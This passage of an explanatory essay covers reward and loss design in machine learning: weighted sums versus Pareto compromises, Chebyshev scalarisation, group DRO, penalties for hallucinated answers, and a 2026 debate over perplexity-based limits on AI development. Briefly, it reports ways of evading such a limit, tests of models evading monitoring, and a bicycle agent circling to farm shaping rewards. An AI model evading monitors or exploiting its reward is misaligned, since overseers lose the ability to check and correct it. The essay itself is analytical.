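Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid weights on rewards. For each objective, their algorithm finds a change to the current policy that improves results on that objective alone, subject to a limit on the size of the change. It then trains one policy to combine these changes. Multiplying an objective's rewards by 1,000 makes no difference, because the limit applies to the policy, not the reward. But the limits only set how much influence each objective has, not how many watt-hours a clean square metre is worth.

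### A compromise that no weighting selects

Weighted sums have another limitation, which remains even when everyone agrees on the units. Suppose the company has three versions of its chatbot, again scored for helpfulness and safety:

- A answers every request, including dangerous ones, and scores (10, 0).
- B refuses every request and scores (0, 10).
- C gives cautious, partial answers and scores (4, 4).

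C is Pareto-optimal, because A is less safe and B is less helpful. If w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on safety, the totals are:

A = 10w

B = 10(1 − w)

C = 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the better of A and B always scores at least 5. C always scores 4, so no value of w ranks it first.

| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
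| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | B |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4 | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | A and B tie |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4 | A |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | A |

As the weight passes one half, the best chatbot changes from one that refuses everything to one that answers everything. A developer who adjusts the weight by trial and error will see only these two and may conclude that no compromise exists.

On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The best policy is the last one the line touches as it slides away from the origin without turning. That policy is A or B whatever the slope, because C lies where the front bends inward, on the origin's side of the straight line from A to B, which passes through (5, 5).

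The outer boundary that such lines can touch is called the convex hull, and it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Vamplew and colleagues note that no linear weighting favours a solution in a dent. If C scored (6, 6), it would stick out beyond the line from A to B and win for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

Roijers and colleagues describe the same problem at the mine. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has smaller amounts of both. The owner might reasonably prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. But if no pair of prices would make that site the most profitable, no weighted sum of the two amounts would rank it first.

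### If the agent can toss a coin

The main reply to this example is that the company doesn't need C, because it can toss a coin before each conversation and use A for heads and B for tails. The average scores are then (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives. C was Pareto-optimal only because the options didn't include such mixtures.

Roijers and colleagues show why mixtures are always enough for the averages. By mixing neighbouring policies on the hull, an agent can reach any point on the straight line between them. A policy beyond all of these lines would have the highest total for some set of weights. But once the weights are fixed, the task has an ordinary scalar reward, and some policy without randomness achieves the highest total. That policy would already be a corner of the hull, so nothing can lie beyond the lines. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective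 Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that with K objectives, an agent never needs to mix more than K policies, as long as the scoring rule improves whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* therefore says that some weighting can recover every Pareto-optimal point. In the chatbot example, equal weights recover (5, 5), but they also give A, B and every mixture of them the same total of 5. With any other weights, the best policy is A alone or B alone. The company has to choose the fifty-fifty mixture in some other way.

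An agent can sometimes balance its objectives without choosing at random. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White (1982) in which an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking (1, 1) gives a return of (10, 10), while alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives about (15.8, 14.2) in every run. The chatbot cannot alternate like this for a user who has only one conversation with it.

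### Good on average or good every time

With the coin toss, half of the conversations are with a chatbot that answers dangerous requests and half are with one that refuses everything, so no conversation scores (5, 5). Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment as a case where tossing a coin may be inappropriate. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) explains that a patient whose treatment trades a cure against side effects cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients.

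There are therefore two ways to apply a utility function to several objectives:

- Utility of the average return: average each objective over many runs, then apply the utility function to the averages. Researchers call this the scalarised expected returns criterion.
- Average utility of the return: apply the utility function to each run, then average the results. Researchers call this the expected scalarised returns criterion.

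Suppose the company's utility function is the lower of the two scores, because a chatbot is only as good as its weaker side.

| Policy | Utility of the average return | Average utility of the return |
|---|---|---|
| C in every conversation | 4 | 4 |
| A or B by coin toss | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss is better than C if only the averages matter, but worse if each conversation matters. With a weighted sum, the two criteria always give the same ranking, because the average of the totals equals the total of the averages. A weighted sum therefore gives the coin toss the same average score as a chatbot that scores (5, 5) every time.

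The randomisation reply works when good runs can make up for bad ones. The hospital pays one electricity bill a month, so it can reasonably judge its robot's electricity use by the average. But a visitor bruised by the robot gains nothing from its smooth trips on other days.

Hayes and colleagues report that researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning mostly use the utility of the average return and have neglected the average utility of the returns, which is the usual choice in game theory. One reason is that many learning algorithms rely on the value of a situation being the reward now plus the value of what follows, which no longer holds when the utility function is not a weighted sum.

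In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the utility is the lower of two totals, and an agent has to choose between final rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), because (7, 7) has a higher minimum than (3, 8). If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), because (5, 5) has a higher minimum than (9, 4). The agent therefore has to keep track of its past rewards, like the robot with the square-root rule for parcels.

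### Chebyshev scalarisation

Some scoring rules can select C without a coin toss. Chebyshev scalarisation, also spelled Tchebycheff, measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point, which has the best value for every objective. It then scores the policy by its worst weighted shortfall:

score = the largest of wᵢ × |zᵢ − Vᵢ|

Here zᵢ is the ideal value for objective i, and the lowest score wins. For the three chatbots, the ideal point is (10, 10). With equal weights of 0.5:

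| Policy | Shortfall in helpfulness | Shortfall in safety | Weighted shortfalls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 0 | 10 | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| B (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| C (4, 4) | 6 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 |

C wins because its worst shortfall is the smallest. A's perfect helpfulness does nothing to offset its lack of safety. C also wins for any weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625, so the company does not need an exact weight.

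The choice between averages and single conversations still matters. The coin toss gets 2.5 and beats C if the company applies the rule to average scores, but it gets 5 and loses to C if the company applies the rule to each conversation.

Scoring by the worst shortfall alone ranks (4, 4) and (9, 4) equally, because both fall 6 points short on safety. Roijers and colleagues use a version that adds a very small multiple of the sum of the weighted shortfalls, which ranks (9, 4) higher. They cite a result by Perny and Weng that, under this version, every Pareto-optimal policy, including those in dents, is the best one for some weights.

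Chebyshev scalarisation still requires weights and comparable units, and it also requires a choice of ideal point. If the company decides that an ideal chatbot would score 20 for helpfulness, the scores with equal weights become 5 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C, and A wins with the lowest score.

Unlike a weighted sum, it also can't be calculated for each step and then added up. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent receives rewards of (0, 3) and then (3, 0), and the ideal point is (3, 3). The total reward matches the ideal, so the run has no shortfall. But scoring each step separately, with equal weights, gives a shortfall of about 1.5 at both steps, or about 3 in total. The rule has to be applied to the run as a whole, which ordinary algorithms are not built to do.

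### How the rules perform in practice

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared three learning methods. Two learn a separate action value for each objective and combine them to choose an action, one with a weighted sum and the other with Chebyshev scalarisation. With either method, each training run uses one set of weights and produces one policy. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, keeps several value vectors for each action and looks for the whole Pareto front in a single run, without using weights.

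Their first test was a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid game in which a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every step. More distant treasures are worth more. The front has 10 solutions, and all but the two at its ends lie in a dent. Shah and Jeewa trained the two weighted methods with 11 sets of weights, spaced 0.1 apart, for 400,000 steps each. They repeated everything with 10 random seeds and averaged the results.

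| | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
| Distance from the true front | 4.12 | 3.61 | 0.14 | 0 |

As expected from the geometry, the weighted sum found only the two ends of the front and missed every compromise between them. The ends are the nearest treasure, worth 1, and the most distant one, worth 18.61 after discounting. The failure barely shows in hypervolume, a standard measure of success. Hypervolume is the area between the solutions and a fixed bad reference point, and the two ends alone cover 97% of the possible area.

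The result for Chebyshev scalarisation is more surprising, since in theory it can select all 10 solutions. Shah and Jeewa found that it reached some solutions during training and then lost them. They suspect that it favours certain regions of the front. The loss of additivity is another likely cause, because the method applies the rule to action values at each step, which does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal policy.

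The second test, Four-Room, is a larger game in which an agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal. Its true front is unknown, and Pareto Q-learning could not handle so many situations. With 64 sets of weights and 800,000 steps each, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarisation. It found more solutions (12 against 9 in the results table, 14 against 11 in the text) and had a larger hypervolume (71.38 against 49). Most of the 64 sets of weights led to a solution that another set had already found, or to none. Two small games are not enough to show which rule is better in general, but the reversal suggests that the answer depends on the shape of the front.

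### Equal steps in weight, unequal steps in behaviour

When the front has no dents, every compromise is within reach, but it is hard to tell from the weight which one the agent will choose. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) compares the weight to a dial that moves a point along the front at an uneven speed.

They give a formula for the case where training penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy. The penalty makes the agent randomise, so even the three chatbots produce a smooth front. If the reference policy uses A, B and C equally often and the penalty strength is 1, the probability of each chatbot is proportional to e raised to the power of its weighted total. With equal weights, the agent uses A and B 42% of the time each and C 16% of the time, and its average helpfulness is 4.8. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the average to 8.3, while raising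 it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.03.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect in four tasks. In each task, they trained policies with evenly spaced weights and divided the largest gap between neighbouring points on the front by the smallest. Evenly spaced points would give a ratio of 1.

| Task | Objectives | Ratio with even weights | Ratio with SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Treasure and time | 17.16 | 1.45 |
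| Fishwood | Fish and wood | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Mountain car | Speed and little use of the engine | 74.96 | 3.75 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts by a small language model | Quality and factual accuracy | 5.89 | 2.93 |

The size of the problem varies. Evenly spaced weights worked well in Fishwood, and the mountain-car figure is an average of eight runs that differed enormously. The last column shows the ratios for SURF, the paper's method for choosing better weights. SURF trains policies at evenly spaced weights, measures the distances between the resulting points, picks new weights that should divide the total distance equally, and repeats the process. It needs results from the task, which a designer does not have when choosing the first weights.

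Replacing the weighted sum does not always remove the gaps. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to divide a simulated city's resources according to a list of weights that the user can change at any time. They used a smooth version of Chebyshev scalarisation, which handles dents in the front better than a weighted sum but still did poorly when the front had both dents and breaks. In one task, an objective gave no reward until the city had produced more than five units of a good, so the sensible choices were to produce well over five units or none at all. For many weight settings, the agent instead produced too few units to be rewarded and wasted the resources it used.

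## What an average loss or score leaves out

Losses raise the same difficulty as rewards, even when there is only one objective. Suppose the hospital only wants its software to predict how late each delivery will be. Someone still has to decide how much worse a large error is than a small one, and how to combine the errors from different deliveries into one number.

### Same data, different best predictions

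The last five deliveries on a route were 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 minutes late, and the software has to predict, with a single number, how many minutes late the next one will be. Absolute error is the distance between the prediction and the outcome. Squared error is that distance multiplied by itself.

| Prediction (minutes) | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 |
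| 2 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 80 | 8 |

If four deliveries arrive on time and a fifth is 10 minutes late, the best single prediction of the delay is 2 minutes under squared error and 0 under absolute error. Squared error is always lowest at the mean, and absolute error at the median, which is the middle value when the delays are sorted. Raising the prediction from 0 to 1 minute brings it a minute closer to the late delivery but a minute further from each of the other four, so the total absolute error rises from 10 to 13 minutes. The total squared error falls from 100 to 85, because the squared error on the late delivery drops from 100 to 81 and the other four add only 1 each.

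The more useful prediction depends on what it is for. A manager planning staff time for 100 deliveries should use 2 minutes, because the delays will add up to about 200 minutes. A nurse who wants to know whether the next parcel will be on time should use 0, because four out of five deliveries were on time and none was 2 minutes late.

The hospital might also think that underestimating a delay is worse than overestimating it. Suppose the loss charges w points for each minute of underestimation and 1 point for each minute of overestimation. For a prediction p between 0 and 10, the total over the five deliveries is

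w(10 − p) + 4p

The best prediction is 0 if w is 3.9 and 10 if w is 4.1. A 5% change in one weight moves the prediction from one end of the range to the other, just as a small change in the bump penalty moved the robot from the lobby to the corridor. With squared distances, the best prediction is 10w/(w + 4), so the same change in w only moves it from 4.94 to 5.06. The form of the loss therefore affects both the best prediction and how sensitive it is to the weights.

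### People whom the average hides

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two models that identify patients from photographs. Model A makes errors on 2% of the patients in a group that makes up 95% of the total, and on 40% of everyone else. Model B makes errors on 4% of both groups. Model A has the lower average error, at 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. For a million patients, the errors are:

| | Larger group (950,000 people) | Smaller group (50,000 people) | Total |
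|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 19,000 | 20,000 | 39,000 |
| Model B | 38,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

An average over people weights each group by its share of the population. Here, one percentage point of error in the larger group counts as much as 19 points in the smaller one. That ratio comes from the mix of patients in the hospital's data, not from a choice the hospital made. At another hospital where the smaller group made up 6% of patients, Model A's average error would be 4.28%, higher than Model B's.

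There is still a good argument for using the average. Model A makes 1,000 fewer mistakes, so a patient who did not know which group they were in would run a lower risk with it. If a mistake only means a receptionist has to type in a name, the hospital might reasonably choose Model A. The argument is weaker if mistakes are serious or if the same people suffer them on every visit.

### Training for the worst-off group

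Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. It gives every group a weight and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply each group's weight by e raised to the power of its loss times a step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted sum of the groups' losses.

With a step size of 1 and Model A's error rates as the losses, the smaller group's weight rises from 50% to 59% after one round. If the losses did not change, the weight would reach 87% after five rounds. In practice, the model improves on the smaller group as that group's weight grows, so the weight rises more slowly.

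Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) applied group DRO to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In one test, most waterbirds in the training photographs appeared in front of water, so a model could do well on average by looking at the background and still fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Group DRO made no difference at first, because a large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, which leaves every group with a training loss near zero and the method with nothing to rebalance. When they stopped training early or strongly penalised large parameters, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

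Choosing a model by its worst group's error can add many more errors in other groups when one group is harder for reasons that training cannot fix. Suppose the smaller group's photographs are so blurred that no model could get below 30% error on them. Model C has error rates of 2% in the larger group and 32% in the smaller one, while Model D has 20% and 31%. D is better if judged by the worst group alone, but per million patients it makes 500 fewer errors than C in the smaller group and 171,000 more in the larger one. A worst-group loss is therefore also a single number with an extreme trade-off between groups, because it ignores every group except the worst.

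One remedy is to count only the error above what a good model could achieve. If the lowest possible error rates are 1% and 30%, Model C exceeds them by 1 and 2 points and Model D by 19 and 1, so C is better by this measure. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *DoReMi* to choose the mixture of text for training a language model. They ran group DRO on a small model with 280 million parameters, treating sources such as web pages and books as groups and measuring each loss relative to a reference model. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the resulting mixture. Its average accuracy on later tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the default mixture, and it predicted text from every source better, including sources whose share of the training data had shrunk. The default mixture was therefore not Pareto-optimal, and improving on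 it required no trade-off between sources.

Group DRO also needs someone to define the groups and label each example with its group. If Model A's 40% error rate on the smaller group came from an 80% error rate on one half and no errors on the other, the method would not detect the difference unless the labels separated the two halves.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2021) showed that, for image classifiers, making the groups equally common during training works about as well as more elaborate methods. Researchers have since used group DRO to train language models. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) used it to fit a model to the opinions of several populations at once, and improved results for the worst-served population. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement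 Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied it to reasoning problems, grouped by how hard the model currently finds them. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by about 10% in relative terms. The worst-off group here is a set of hard problems, so the method mainly directs effort to where the model can still learn.

### When guessing beats admitting ignorance

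An accuracy score gives 0 to both wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, though a user may value them very differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy whenever the model has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

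They propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If p is the probability of being right and k is the penalty, then

expected score for answering = p − k(1 − p)

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer loses 3, a model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. Abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain. With a penalty of k, answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is greater than k/(k + 1), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues want each test to state its threshold in the instructions, so that everyone, including the model, can see how errors are weighed against abstentions.

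The choice can change which model looks best. In a post about the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking. With a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, which is worse than a program that always answers "I don't know". A high penalty can therefore reward a useless model, like the chatbot that refuses every request.

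Kalai and colleagues also argue that some of a model's errors arise in its initial training, before any test is scored, because many facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. A better score cannot teach the model birthdays it doesn't know, but it can stop later training from rewarding the model for making them up.

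In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Across four question-answering benchmarks, these models gave 28.9% fewer false answers than models trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and a combined measure of truthfulness rose by 21.1%. This is direct evidence that the definition of the score affects behaviour. The size of the penalty also matters. At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.2 under the *TruthRL* reward, which is better than the 0 for abstaining. If the penalty for a wrong answer were above 1.5, for example 3, abstaining would score better.

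A reward can also score the model's stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 points if it states 60% confidence and 0.2 if it states 100%. The training made stated confidence more reliable without reducing accuracy. Users can then set their own confidence thresholds, so the designer does not have to choose one penalty for all of them.

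### Several tasks in one loss

Many models learn several tasks at once. A car's camera software, for example, may label each part of an image as road, pedestrian or building, and also estimate how far away everything is. The usual loss is a weighted sum of the losses for each task. During training, the task with the largest loss can dominate each adjustment to the model.

Researchers have therefore developed methods that balance the tasks at every step. Training computes a gradient for each task, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce that task's loss fastest. Suppose the model has only two parameters, and the best direction is (4, 0) for labelling and (−1, 1) for distance. Their sum is (3, 1). We can estimate how a step of (3, 1) affects each task by multiplying its entries by the matching entries of the task's best direction and adding the products. The result is 3 ×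 4 + 1 × 0 = 12 for labelling, which improves, and 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2 for distance, which gets worse.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that removes the part of each task's direction that works against the other task. Here, (4, 0) becomes (2, 2) and (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1). Their sum, (2, 3), is a step that improves labelling by 8 and distance by 1.

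The new step is also a weighted sum of the original directions, with weights of 1.25 and 3. A designer who had given distance enough weight from the start could have improved both tasks without surgery. Real methods recalculate these weights at every step, so the example does not prove that fixed weights always do as well. Two groups of researchers tested whether they do.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added up the losses with equal weights. With standard techniques to stabilise training and prevent overfitting, this matched or beat the specialised methods on image tasks and simulated robot control. It also took less computation, because most of the specialised methods need a separate gradient for every task. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning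 Even Help?*, tried many weightings on translation and image tasks. They found that a well-tuned weighted sum could match every compromise the specialised methods reached, whereas a poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is.

Later work has mostly supported them, with one important qualification. *Challenging Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence that conflicting gradient directions are a special problem of multi-task training, since they also occur between examples of a single task. Multi-task training differs in that gradients vary in size between tasks, and Adam, a widely used training algorithm, partly corrects for that. The qualification comes from *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), which proves that for some simple networks with too few parameters to fit every task,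 some Pareto-optimal models can't be reached with any choice of weights, and balanced compromises are the most likely to be missed. A large network may have enough capacity to do every task well, which leaves little to trade off.

None of this determines which weights a designer should use. Xin and colleagues had to train many models to see the available compromises, and a person still has to choose between better labels and better distances. With dozens of tasks, trying every combination of weights is impossible, so *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Bejnordi, 2023) adjusts the weights automatically while a population of models trains. This search still needs a score for picking the best model in the population.

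### Perplexity as a yardstick for AI

In November 2026, a loss became the subject of a dispute about how to limit AI development. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. If a model gives every actual token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. A model that gives half the actual tokens a probability of 100% and the other half 25% has the same loss and perplexity.

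In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He argues that we should track progress in prediction because most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Under his proposal, labs would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not pass them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

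Pachocki published the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, for OpenAI's models. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest ones. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The figures cover 13 models and average the loss over one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase, so they don't necessarily show how well a model predicts other kinds of text, such as medical notes or Swahili.

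*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that average loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. But the blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

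*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, centres on what loss leaves out. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

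| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss implies a minimum level of capability but not a maximum.

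Kaplan had two further objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises in Chinese. First, a lab could avoid the limit with almost no downside by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Second, a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make models more dangerous even while the loss stays within it.

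Comparing losses between labs is also difficult because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A shared test set would help, but comparing models that split text into tokens differently would still require a common unit, such as loss per character.

Even as a measure of prediction, perplexity can rank the less accurate model higher. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose two models each choose between two possible tokens ten times. One is right nine times and always gives its choice a probability of 99.9%. The other is right eight times and always gives its choice 80%. The first has a perplexity of 2.00 and the second 1.65 (lower is better), because the first model's one confident mistake raises its perplexity more than its correct choices lower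 it. That ranking may be right for a user who relies on the stated probabilities, but it is wrong for one who sees only the chosen token.

The two labs disagree less than this exchange might suggest, since Pachocki asked for other measurements alongside perplexity and Kaplan supports sharing loss data. Kaplan would add a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the results. The capability score is itself an average over many tests, so a model could become much better at one dangerous skill while its score barely changed. The evasion test would catch such a change only if the skill were evasion, and only if the labs set a separate limit for that test that good results on other tests could not offset.

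## Why a small change in the reward can switch the best policy

An agent stands in a corridor with a goal ten steps to its left and a pit one step to its right. Reaching the goal pays +1, falling into the pit pays −1, and either one ends the run. Every step also pays c, a step reward that the designer can choose. There is no discounting, so walking to the goal brings a total of 1 + 10c and stepping into the pit brings −1 + c. The two totals are equal when

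1 + 10c = −1 + c

which gives c = −2/9, or about −0.222.

| Step reward c | Total for the goal | Total for the pit | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.23 | −1.30 | −1.23 | Step into the pit |
| −0.22 | −1.20 | −1.22 | Walk to the goal |
| −0.01 | 0.90 | −1.01 | Walk to the goal |
| +0.01 | 1.10 | −0.99 | Never finish |

When c is below −2/9, the nine extra steps to the goal subtract more than the 2-point difference between the goal and the pit. The best policy also switches at c = 0. When c is 0.01, an agent that walks back and forth for 200 steps collects 2 points, more than it would get by going straight to the goal. It can always collect more by walking longer, so the best policy is never to finish.

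Raising c from −0.22 to −0.01 doesn't change the best policy, although that change is 21 times as large as the one from −0.23 to −0.22, which does. As c falls past −2/9, the agent goes from reaching the goal in every run to reaching it in none, but the best possible total passes smoothly through −1.22, so the switch doesn't show up in the score.

### The same effect in a textbook grid world

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a more complex version of this example in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their AI textbook. Their agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. The exit in the top right corner gives a reward of +1, and the exit just below it gives −1. The agent moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. Near the −1 exit, it can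 slip in, so the step reward determines how much risk is worth taking to save time.

| Step reward | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it pays −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk falling into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round to avoid most of the risk |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all |
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits for ever |

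Six more policies are optimal in other ranges. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) explains the odd-looking cautious policy in the fourth row. In the square beside the −1 exit, the agent keeps walking into the wall on the opposite side. It bumps into the wall 80% of the time and otherwise slips up or down, so it can never slip into the exit. In the bottom right corner, the same move gets the agent out on only one try in ten. But if each try reduces the total reward by 0.02, ten tries reduce it by 0.2, which is better than risking a loss of 1.

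An agent that starts in the third square of the bottom row, diagonally below the −1 exit, can go up past the exit or left round the wall. At a step reward of −0.04, Gao calculates a value of 0.651 for going left and 0.632 for going up, leaving out the reward for the first step. The better choice switches from left to up when the step reward falls to about −0.0448.

| Route | Average steps | Chance of falling into −1 | Total at −0.044 | Total at −0.046 |
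|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, the long way | 8.4 | 2.6% | 0.578 | 0.561 |
| Up, the shortcut | 4.1 | 12.2% | 0.574 | 0.566 |

Raising the penalty per step by 0.002 makes an accident almost five times as likely under the best policy. The best total reward falls only from 0.578 to 0.566.

### Scaling the reward and adding a constant

Some edits never change the best policy, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, as when the hospital's weights are rescaled to add up to 1. But every term has to be multiplied by that number. Converting only the vacuuming robot's areas to square metres changed its best plan.

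Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if runs never end or all last the same number of steps. In runs that never end, with γ = 0.9, an extra 0.02 per step adds 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 to the return of every policy. When the agent can end the run, though, a positive constant rewards it for continuing. In the corridor, adding 0.02 to a step reward of −0.01 changes the best policy from walking to the goal to never reaching it.

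Human choices between clips of equal length don't fully determine the reward that a model should learn from them. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts these choices using only the difference between two scores, so it makes the same prediction for clips scoring 1 and 2 as for clips scoring 16 and 17. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that adding a constant to the learned reward leaves the human choices exactly as likely but can change which policies are optimal. The choices therefore can't determine whether finishing should be better for the agent than continuing.

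The paper's remedy is to add an imaginary state after the end of each run, where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward. Some training clips then extend into this state, and its fixed reward keeps the other rewards from drifting up or down together. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) tested this on a learned function whose highest value should be zero. Adding the state brought the highest value closer to zero at every training set size. The remedy assumes that people consider the time after a run to be worth nothing, which may be false if finishing frees a robot for other useful work.

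### Hints that backfire and hints that cannot

An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may take a very long time to find it. Designers therefore often add small rewards as hints, a practice called reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap, it collected the reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

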